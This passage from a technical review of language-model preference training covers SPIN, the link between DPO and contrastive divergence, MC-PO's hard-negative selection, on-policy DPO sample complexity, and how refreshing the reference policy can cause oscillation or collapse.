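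The experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dataset and used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. After the first round, the researchers trained on negatives from both the latest model and the round before. Over four rounds, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and the MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the average and the second added 1.32. Gains of more than 10 points on GSM8K and more than 5 on TruthfulQA account for nearly all of the first-round improvement. From the same starting model, DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 did about as well as one round of SPIN and worse than two.

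Further fine-tuning on the same data improved the average by less than one point. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found little difference between fine-tuning and DPO with the model's own negatives. There are two possible explanations, which the experiments don't separate. First, SPIN's chosen responses, unlike those in Pan and colleagues' experiments, were not new to the model, so ordinary fine-tuning had less left to learn. Second, SPIN keeps its negatives fixed for two passes through the data, long enough for its updates to move away from the likelihood gradient and exaggerate the differences between the data and the model.

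A model trained with SPIN is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits how well the model can perform.

### Contrastive divergence

For a model $p_\theta=\tilde p_\theta/Z_\theta$ whose normalizing constant nobody can compute, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood at a data sample $y_0$ is

$$-\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y_0)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\tilde p_\theta(y)\big].$$

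The second term is the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$, and estimating it requires samples from the model. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, obtains approximate samples by starting a Markov chain at $y_0$ and running it for a few steps, often only one. Each step uses a random rule, called a kernel, that moves from one sample to the next and leaves the distribution $p_\theta$ unchanged.

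Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, prove that ranking NCE is contrastive divergence with a single step of a particular kernel. The kernel draws $J$ samples from a proposal distribution $q$, which is the noise distribution in NCE. It weights these samples and $y_0$ in proportion to $\tilde p_\theta/q$, then moves to one of the $J+1$ samples with probability equal to its normalized weight. Averaging the contrastive divergence gradient over this choice gives exactly the ranking NCE gradient.

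In the model that links ranking NCE to DPO, $\tilde p_\theta=\mu\,e^{\hat r_\theta}$. If the negatives come from $\mu$, that factor cancels and the weights are proportional to $e^{\hat r_\theta}$. The gradient is

$$-\nabla\hat r_\theta(y_0)+\sum_{j=0}^{J}w_j\,\nabla\hat r_\theta(y_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(y_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\hat r_\theta(y_i)}}.$$

With one negative, $w_1=\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_0))$, which is the pair's weight in DPO. So ordinary DPO with random negatives from $\mu$ already performs one step of contrastive divergence, and the pair's weight is the probability that the kernel moves from the chosen response to the negative.

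Olmin and colleagues also prove that if the noise distribution matches the current model, the expected gradient is $J/(J+1)$ times the likelihood gradient. With $J=1$ this is Goodfellow's factor of one half. They conclude that noise should resemble the model rather than the data. In a test with five-dimensional Gaussians, noise copied from the current model gave the fastest convergence, and noise trained to imitate the model did much better than noise with the exact data distribution. This result concerns the gradient during training, whereas Chehab and colleagues asked which fixed noise gives the smallest final error. By the end of successful training, the model and the data have the same distribution.

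For DPO, the advice is harder to follow than it looks, because the proposal $\mu$ has to match $p_\theta\propto\mu\,e^{\hat r_\theta}$, not the language model. The two are equal only if every response has the same implicit reward, which means $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This holds at the first step of DPO and at the start of each SPIN round, but not afterwards.

### How MC-PO picks a negative

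Chen, Liu and colleagues, who derived DPO from ranking NCE, use the kernel to select negatives. Their method, MC-PO, takes a prompt with a chosen response $y_0$ and several candidate negatives, and works as follows:

1. It calculates the implicit reward of the chosen response and of each candidate under the current model.
2. It turns these rewards into probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r_\theta}$.
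3. It draws one response with those probabilities and uses it as the negative.
4. It takes a DPO step on the resulting pair.

The candidates can come from any source and stay fixed during training, but the kernel's selection among them changes as the model trains. A candidate with a high implicit reward is a hard negative because it is hard for the model to rank below the chosen response. If the kernel draws the chosen response as the negative, the pair has no gradient.

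Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that hard negatives give a more accurate estimate of the gradient of the normalizing constant, because the exact gradient is an average over $p_\theta$, where responses with high implicit rewards are more common. They add that a hard negative produces a larger DPO gradient, but a larger gradient is not necessarily more accurate, and the accuracy argument fails for the loss they use.

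The kernel already draws harder negatives more often, so to get the contrastive divergence gradient from a single draw $y_z$, the update should be $-\nabla\hat r_\theta(y_0)+\nabla\hat r_\theta(y_z)$ with no further weight. The DPO loss multiplies this by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_z)-\hat r_\theta(y_0))$, which counts hardness a second time. For example, if the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 0 and 2, contrastive divergence gives the candidates weights of 0.11 and 0.79, a ratio of about 7. MC-PO gives them expected weights of 0.05 and 0.69, a ratio of 13.

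This changes the policy that training approaches. Suppose the chosen responses come from $\pi_w$, the candidates come independently from $\mu$, and no judge compares them. Updates that favour $a$ over $b$ have a total weight proportional to $\pi_w(a)\,\mu(b)\,e^{2\hat r_\theta(b)}$, and updates in the other direction have $\pi_w(b)\,\mu(a)\,e^{2\hat r_\theta(a)}$. All other factors are the same for both. They balance when $e^{2\hat r_\theta}\propto\pi_w/\mu$, which gives

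$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\mu}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

With random negatives from $\mu$, the exponent would be $1/\beta$, so hard selection has the same effect on the limit as doubling $\beta$, however many candidates there are. In the running example with $\beta=1$ and candidates from the reference policy, random negatives lead to the chosen source, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), while MC-PO leads to (0.34, 0.32, 0.34).

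A developer can avoid the double counting by removing the DPO weight from pairs that the kernel selects, or by using all candidates in the ranking loss. The second option gives the average update over all possible draws, so it has less random variation, but it requires a gradient for every candidate.

A similar problem arises in text retrieval and entity linking, where a model must pick the correct label from a very large set. In *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, Zhang and Stratos (2021) study a ranking loss that draws negatives from the current model and doesn't correct for how often each label appears as a negative. They state that the gradient is unbiased once the model is correct, but a case with two labels and one negative contradicts this. If the true probability of the first label is 0.9 and the model is correct, the classifier picks that label with an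 average probability of 0.972 instead of 0.9. Training would then lower the model's probability for the first label from 0.9 to 0.75.

In their experiments, hard negatives nonetheless produced a much smaller bias than random ones. Common practice also differs from the theorem by excluding the correct label and duplicates from the negatives, which makes the loss exact when there are two labels.

### The online version and its condition

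Chen, Liu and colleagues also prove that the kernel's estimate of $\nabla\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if the chosen response comes from $p_\theta$. They present this as an explanation for why online methods have an advantage. Their online version, OnMC-PO, samples several responses from the current model and has a judge pick the best one as the chosen response.

But the full gradient also contains $-\nabla\hat r_\theta(y_0)$. If $y_0$ comes from $p_\theta$, the average of this term is $-\nabla\log Z_\theta$, which exactly cancels the unbiased estimate. The expected update is then zero, so the model would learn nothing. OnMC-PO can learn because the judge picks the best response, which breaks the condition. The model's own samples also generally come from $\pi_\theta$ rather than $p_\theta$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why online training works better.

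### MC-PO's results

The experiments started from three models. For fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the data came from Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. The researchers used the top response as the chosen one, removed the second, and kept the other five as candidates for the rejected one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its own six responses to each prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model selected the best. OnMC-PO generated new responses three times during training.

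The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with Mistral Large as the judge. The figures are means and standard deviations over three random seeds. The table includes CPO, a method that needs no reference policy, because it was the only one of the ten baselines to beat MC-PO on any test.

| Starting model and test | DPO | CPO | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
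|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 55.3 ± 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 65.3 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.2 |
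| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 77.9 ± 1.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.9 |

MC-PO had a higher mean than DPO in all six comparisons, but in three of them the lead was smaller than DPO's standard deviation. Its advantage in consistency was clearer, because it varied less between seeds in all six. For the Instruct model, an online version of DPO with random negatives matched OnMC-PO on AlpacaEval, at 72.6, and scored 73.3 on Arena-Hard, 4.4 points below OnMC-PO. On that model, OnMC-PO's AlpacaEval gain over offline DPO therefore came entirely from fresh responses, not from selecting hard negatives.

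Using more negatives per prompt provides a test of the normalizing-constant argument. The researchers compared random selection with the kernel on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT:

| Negatives per prompt | Random, AlpacaEval | Kernel, AlpacaEval | Random, Arena-Hard | Kernel, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| 2 | 33.7 ± 0.5 | 36.7 ± 0.6 | 61.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 0.6 |
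| 3 | 34.4 ± 0.6 | 37.4 ± 0.1 | 61.2 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 0.1 |

Using more random negatives also gives a more accurate estimate of the constant. This made results more consistent but hardly raised the win rate, and three random negatives did no better than one from the kernel. The kernel's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than a more accurate estimate, such as the extra weight it gives to strong candidates. Training DPO on the chosen response paired separately with each candidate also scored lower than MC-PO, with 34.2 on AlpacaEval and 59.6 on Arena-Hard. It took four times as long as ordinary DPO, whereas MC-PO takes about 30 per cent longer than ordinary DPO.

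Two variants replaced the random draw with a fixed rule. Max took the candidate with the highest implicit reward, and Min took the one with the lowest. With five candidates, Max and MC-PO did best, while Min had lower win rates and varied more between runs. The advantage of MC-PO and Max shrank as the researchers removed the highest-ranked candidates. Removing them reduced both the quality and the number of candidates, so either or both could explain the smaller advantage.

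The kernel was also less selective than the term "hard negative" suggests. All methods with a $\beta$ set it to 0.01. At that value, one candidate is twice as likely to be chosen as another only if their log-probability ratios to the reference differ by 69. At the start of training all the probability ratios are one, so the kernel chooses at random, and it can favour hard candidates only after the model has moved far from the reference. Max does not have this delay, because even a tiny difference in implicit reward determines its choice.

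Chen, Liu and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, which still presents MC-PO as a way to sample hard negatives.

### Near-copies and negatives that are too good

A negative can be hard because it is a good response or because its text is almost identical to the chosen one. To test the second case, Chen, Liu and colleagues copied each chosen response and swapped two randomly selected tokens. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, using this copy either as the negative every time or as one more candidate.

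| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, near-copy always the negative | 1.08 ± 0.6 | 3.17 ± 0.9 |
| DPO, random candidate | 23.62 ± 2.81 | 50.51 ± 5.59 |
| MC-PO | 28.98 ± 1.34 | 58.09 ± 2.63 |

Using only near-copies of the chosen responses as negatives left the model almost unusable. The gradients of the two responses nearly cancel, so the model learns little beyond where the swapped tokens belong. *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) describes a related failure in a version of NCE that makes noise by slightly altering each data sample. If the alterations are too small, the model fails to learn the global structure of the data.

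Near-copies among the candidates hurt MC-PO less than DPO, but they still lowered its AlpacaEval score by about 7 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that MC-PO favors negatives that are hard in meaning over ones with similar wording. The kernel doesn't guarantee this, because it compares only implicit rewards, and a near-copy of the chosen response can share its high reward. A developer can remove near-copies more reliably by measuring how many tokens differ.

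Another problem is that a language model's response can be better than the chosen one, and source-labelling still marks it as rejected. This doesn't happen in entity linking, where every label except the correct one is wrong, so even a hard negative is a mistake. In the running example, the negative is better than the chosen response in 16 per cent of pairs at the start. If the model comes to match the chosen source, that share rises to 31 per cent, and the negative is worse in another 31 per cent.

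With equal weights, the updates from these pairs cancel on average, which is why self-contrastive estimation can stop at the right distribution. Hard selection upsets this balance because it picks better responses as negatives more often. If the implicit rewards rank the responses correctly, a negative chosen as the highest-ranked of five candidates from the reference policy is better than the chosen response 40 per cent of the time. This rule rejects good responses more often as the model's ranking becomes more accurate.

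Ranking the candidates first reduces the risk, but mistakes are most likely among responses of similar quality, which hard selection also tends to pick. Chen, Liu and colleagues removed Nectar's second-ranked responses to reduce the noise that such mistakes add to the pairs. MC-PO did worse when the next-best responses were removed as well, which suggests that removing too many candidates hurts performance.

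## Repeated on-policy sampling: faster learning and its risks

When a judge labels pairs drawn from the current model, DPO's optimal policy stays the same in every round, provided that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can express the reward. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated on-policy rounds can still reach that policy with far fewer comparisons than any method that samples only from the starting model.

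### How one round helps the next

The analysis covers linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\varphi(x,y)},$$

where $\varphi$ is a known vector of $d$ features with length at most 1, and $\theta$ has length at most $R$. Some $\theta^*$ has to give the optimal policy $\pi^*$ exactly, so the true reward is $\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\varphi$ plus a constant for each prompt. Training starts at the reference policy, where $\theta=0$, so $R$ limits how far away the target can be.

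In each round, the current model writes two responses to each of $n$ prompts and the judge labels the pairs. The algorithm then minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference policy never changes.

The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the variance under the target to the variance under the policy that supplies the samples. Suppose the only feature is whether a response includes a worked example. If the target includes one half the time and the starting model includes one once in 1,000 responses, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so $C$ is about 250 when the starting model supplies the samples.

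Let $C(r)$ be the largest coverage term of any policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, the next one is, with high probability, within

$$r_{k+1}=\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)},$$

where $A$ collects the other terms in the bound. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size gives a smaller error.

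The table shows this bound round by round for $C(r)=e^r$ and a starting distance of 10, with a batch just large enough to halve the distance in the first round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage term | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 148 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 0.034 |

The bound stays near 0.034 in further rounds because each round uses only its own batch. If all four batches had come from the starting model, the bound would be 2.5, and reducing it to 0.034 would take about 21,000 batches.

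The number of pairs needed varies by round. In this example, halving the distance five times requires batches in the proportions 881, 24, 8, 9 and 19. Early rounds need more pairs to compensate for poor coverage, and late rounds need more because the estimate must be precise. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using more samples at the beginning and end of training than in the middle.

The method needs no bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem and shows that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which bounds the probability ratio between every candidate optimal policy and the reference policy. That bound can be very large, such as $e^{20}$ in the earlier example.

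### What offline learners pay

In the worst case, any method that uses only judged pairs from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the error in $\theta$ to $\varepsilon$, where $C$ now stands for $C(R)$. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger. If the error is $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence from the target is below $\varepsilon^2$.

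The proof of the offline bound uses a starting policy that almost always gives one response and gives each of $d$ others with probability $e^{1-R}$. The target policy is close to uniform. At $R=10$, each rare response appears about once in 8,100 samples, so nearly every pair compares the common response with itself. No method can learn much about the rewards of the rare responses from these data.

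In this construction, $C$ is about $e^R$. The table shows both formulas with this value substituted, leaving out constants, the number of features and the remaining logarithms.

| R | Target error ε | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 15,000 | 2,500 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.2 million | 101,000 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million | 220 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 330 million | 16 million | 20 |

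Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies $C$. That factor is $1/\varepsilon^2$ offline and $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ on-policy. The total saving is limited, because the number of pairs needed eventually grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in both cases and the ratio levels off at $C/R^2$. On-policy sampling saves little if the starting model already covers the target well. It is also slow to start if that model almost never writes a good response, because the first batch must still contain about $C$ pairs.

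In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) had already found that the number of samples needed for coverage can stay fixed as the target error shrinks. Their two-stage sampler needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of $D^2/\beta^2$ and $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $D$ measures coverage and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall on the KL-penalized objective. That shortfall grows with the square of a small parameter error, so $1/\varepsilon$ here is the same rate as $1/\varepsilon^2$ above.

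### What the rates hide

The on-policy count leaves out a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$, which arises because rewards can differ by up to $2\beta R$ and labels on pairs with very large gaps carry little information. With $R=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the largest gap is 2 and the factor is 55. With $\beta=0.5$, the largest gap is 10 and the factor is about 485 million. Kim and colleagues remove the factor by setting $\beta$ to about $1/R$, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards. Without that assumption, they show that on-policy DPO still does better if $\beta$ is below one quarter and the target error is small enough. Zhao and colleagues also treat the scale of the rewards as a constant.

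Even with bounded rewards, the constants are too large to use in planning a dataset. With ten features, $R=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and the most favourable feature variances under the target, the proof guarantees that each round halves the error only if the batch has more than a million times $C$ pairs, not counting a further logarithmic factor. The theorem explains why later batches are more informative, but it doesn't predict how many pairs a language model will need. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a language model's features change during training.

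### A fixed half that covers every direction

Poor coverage still hurts on-policy DPO in its first round. A second method from Kim and colleagues avoids this by taking half its samples from the current policy and half from a G-optimal design computed before training. In statistics, a design specifies where to take measurements and how often. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over all possible points.

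For the worked-example feature, the optimal design includes an example in half of the responses. The squared distance between each response's features and the average, divided by the variance, is then 1. Under the starting model, this ratio is 999 for a response with a worked example, so an estimate based on that model's samples gives little information about such responses.

With $d$ features, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that some design brings the maximum down to $d$. The same design satisfies D-optimality, the criterion Shen and colleagues used to select pairs. Preference data require an extra step, because comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues find a design over responses for each prompt, then choose how often to use each prompt. This guarantees a maximum of $d^2$ instead of $d$.

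Training then takes two rounds:

1. The design half makes the first estimate accurate in every direction. This limits the ratio between the target's probability and the new policy's for every response, so the new policy covers the target.
2. The current-policy half of the second batch comes from this improved policy. Its comparisons make the second estimate accurate on the responses that the target itself would give.

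The method uses on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, with no coverage term. This again assumes bounded rewards, and $\varepsilon$ measures error on the target's own responses. The method draws each response separately from the mixture, so some pairs compare a response from the model with one from the design. As discussed earlier, these pairs add links to the comparison graph that mixing whole pairs can leave out.

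Building the design for real text is much harder. If every response had its own parameter, the quantity above would be $1/\mu(y)-1$ for a response with probability $\mu(y)$ under the design. The best design would then be uniform over all $10^{500}$ possible responses. A short list of features would avoid this, but the developer would have to know the features in advance, solve an optimization problem over all responses to every prompt, and generate text with the required features. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt, and they did not test the sampler on a language model. Computing the design over a finite pool of candidate responses would be easier, but the design would cover only the directions present in the pool.

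### Tests on language models

The experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO. For summarization, Kim and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The model wrote two summaries per prompt in each of five rounds. The offline baseline trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO had clearly higher win rates and rewards than the offline baseline, which stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

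Both versions trained for the same number of passes, but the on-policy version received five times as many distinct labelled pairs. The theorem compares methods with equal numbers of labels, so a closer test would have given the offline version five fresh batches from the starting model.

For general chat, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0 per cent. Preference distillation is a version of DPO that replaces each label with the win probability implied by the reward model's scores.

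| Method | Offline, 3 passes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |

On-policy DPO overtook offline DPO in the second round, though offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5) and on ARC, a set of science questions (65.6 against 64.5). The researchers measured performance but not coverage, so the results are consistent with their explanation but don't test it directly.

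Kim and colleagues also prove that learning from exact score differences makes the error fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, down to a floor set by the reward model's errors. In this experiment, however, preference distillation finished slightly behind DPO.

### What happens when the reference policy moves

Many iterative methods replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round. With judged pairs, this changes the target. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, normalized. The second applies the same reward again, starting from that policy, and after $K$ rounds

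$$\pi_K\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}.$$

In the running example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, the policy changes as follows:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

The policy matches the intended target after one round and overshoots it in later rounds. Running $K$ rounds with a refreshed reference is equivalent to running one round with $\beta$ divided by $K$, so a developer who fixes the number of rounds in advance could compensate by multiplying $\beta$ by $K$. SPIN also refreshes its reference, but its source-labelled pairs stop favouring any response once the model matches the chosen source, whereas a judge keeps preferring C to B however common C becomes.

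*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) states that iterative DPO with a refreshed reference moves steadily closer to the optimal policy implied by the reward. This is consistent with the table only if the "optimal" policy is the one that always gives the highest-reward response. The sequence of policies approaches that one, but moves away from the KL-penalized target after the first round.

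Refreshing the reference also carries mistakes forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have distorted one policy, using it as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective. In the formula, the exponent becomes the sum of the rewards estimated in each round, so an error the judge repeats grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a fixed reference, each new estimate replaces the last.

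Kim and colleagues tested the effect with REBEL, an earlier method that trains the margin to match the difference between two reward-model scores and refreshes its reference every round. They also tried a corrected version that subtracts part of the implicit reward already learned. Subtracting all of it would be equivalent to keeping the original reference.

| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
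|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with the correction | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

REBEL declined after the third round, as predicted, while the corrected version kept improving. But the decline was only 0.9 points, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs in this experiment.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested for a related effect in personality traits by running repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, neither of the two traits reported for that setting grew stronger. Restarting resets both the policy and the reference, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

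### Cycles that keep turning

Chen and colleagues, whose work on sampling and IPO appeared earlier, study what happens when the trained policy shapes both the next reference and the next samples. In round $t$, the reference is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, and responses come from $\mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is a fixed source. So $\alpha=0$ keeps the original reference and $\alpha=1$ refreshes it completely, while $\lambda$ is the on-policy share of the samples. The IPO update is

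$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,b\,P\mu_t},$$

where $P$ is the table of win probabilities and $b$ is IPO's inverse temperature, renamed to keep $\beta$ for DPO.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. When B becomes common, A wins more of its comparisons and becomes common in turn, which then helps C. If the fixed source and original reference are uniform, so is the balanced policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the IPO policy circles this balance without settling if

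$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

For DPO, $b=1/\beta$ and the second term is 16 times as large. The table gives the thresholds assuming each response beats the next 80 per cent of the time.

| Reference | On-policy share | IPO oscillates if b exceeds | DPO oscillates if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 100% | 5.8 | 0.69 |
| Fixed (α = 0) | 50% | 11.5 | 0.35 |
| Mostly refreshed (α = 0.9) | 100% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
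| Mostly refreshed (α = 0.9) | 50% | 5.0 | 0.79 |
| Fully refreshed (α = 1) | any | always | always |

At the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, with a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples, a cycle in which each response beats the next 54.3 per cent of the time is enough to make DPO unstable.

These thresholds assume that every round trains to its optimum. Stopping each round early helps if the reference is fixed. In the 80 per cent example with $\beta=0.1$ and only on-policy samples, the balanced policy becomes stable if each round moves the log-probabilities less than about 4 per cent of the way to the optimum. If the reference is fully refreshed, smaller steps slow the oscillation but don't stop it from growing.

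Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees IPO will converge from any starting point:

$$\alpha+\frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|<1.$$

The norm measures how far the table is from a table of all ties. For the 80 per cent cycle with a fixed reference and only on-policy samples, the theorem requires $b$ below 3.8. Between 3.8 and 5.8, a policy that starts near the balance returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover other starting points.

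The corresponding DPO condition is far stricter, because it divides by the square of the lowest probability that the fixed source guarantees to any response. With three responses, a uniform fixed source and half the samples on-policy, the theorem requires $\beta$ to be above 72 at the least. DPO may well converge at a much smaller $\beta$, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

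### Collapse onto one response

When preferences are strongly transitive, and so have a consistent ranking, the risk is instead that the policy loses variety. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity, both IPO and DPO with a fully refreshed reference end up always giving the top response. With partial refreshing, the policy keeps some variety but becomes more concentrated as $\alpha$ approaches one.

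For DPO with a perfect Bradley-Terry judge, we can find the limit exactly. The policy converges to

$$\pi_\infty\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta(1-\alpha))},$$

so refreshing with $\alpha=0.5$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and $\alpha=0.8$ has the same effect as dividing it by five. In the running example, these limits are the policies listed above for two and five rounds.

Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, but their evidence is weak. Their IPO bound contains the product $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is zero when training is fully on-policy, so the bound is uninformative in that case. Their DPO bound weakens as the on-policy share rises. In their simulations, a larger on-policy share left IPO policies slightly *more* varied, and in a DPO example it made little difference.

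The researchers simulated the updates for 3,000 rounds on the HelpSteer preference tables described earlier, without training a language model. Raising either $\alpha$ or the product $b\lambda$ increased the average size of the oscillations in the cyclic tables and pushed policies in the transitive ones toward a single response. Some cyclic tables needed much larger values than others before their policies oscillated.

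Further simulations replaced each win probability with the result of five random comparisons and kept the resulting noisy table for the whole run. The same patterns appeared. DPO was more erratic than IPO at large settings, and even a strongly transitive table could produce temporary oscillations.

### Why both results can hold

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse always uses the original reference and samples only from the current policy, which is $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ in the notation of Chen and colleagues. The table above shows DPO oscillating under the same settings, so the difference must come from the preferences.

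Kim and colleagues assume a Bradley-Terry judge, so the sampling policy affects only how precisely each batch estimates a fixed target. With unlimited data, DPO would reach that target in one round and stay there. Chen and colleagues assume unlimited data, so precision is not an issue, and allow preferences that no reward function explains. The samples then determine the target, which determines the next samples. Both papers predict that refreshing the reference will concentrate the policy on the highest-reward response.

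IPO lacks DPO's protection even with a Bradley-Terry judge, because its target moves whenever the current policy supplies the samples.

The type of judge therefore matters for repeated training. A reward model that scores each response separately can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, although it may repeat the same mistakes in every round. A person or language model that compares two responses directly can produce such a cycle. Kim and colleagues used reward models in all their training experiments, so they could not have observed the oscillations that cyclic preferences cause.

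## Distant negatives, long responses and shared parameters

In the on-policy sampling rounds described so far, both responses in a pair come from the same model. If the chosen responses instead come from a large model and the negatives from a very small one, a classifier may be able to tell them apart almost every time. NCE is still consistent if the small model's responses, which serve as the noise, cover the data, but finding the right answer may take an impractical number of training steps or samples.

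### A nearly flat loss

Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a simple case in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*. The data and the noise are both Gaussian with variance 1, the noise has mean 0, and NCE is used to estimate the mean of the data, $R$.

Suppose $R=10$. A model that puts the mean at 9 is wrong, but its classifier works almost as well as the correct one. It switches from "noise" to "data" at 4.5 instead of 5, and almost no samples fall between those points. With 10,000 samples of each kind, neither classifier is likely to make a mistake.

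The loss therefore hardly changes near the true mean. It starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the model equals the noise, and its minimum is within a factor of two of $e^{-R^2/8}$, which is about 0.000004 for $R=10$. The curvature at the minimum shrinks at the same exponential rate. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs exponentially many steps to get close to the true mean, even with unlimited data. Newton's method, which uses the curvature to scale its steps, has the same problem because its standard step size must be tiny.

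Normalized gradient descent, which makes every step the same length, solves this example in a number of steps polynomial in $R$. Liu and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for a broader class of models if the logistic loss is also replaced with an exponential one. Normalized steps beat ordinary ones for both losses in tests with 100 steps on Gaussian data and 2,000 steps on images of handwritten digits. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when the two distributions are far apart.

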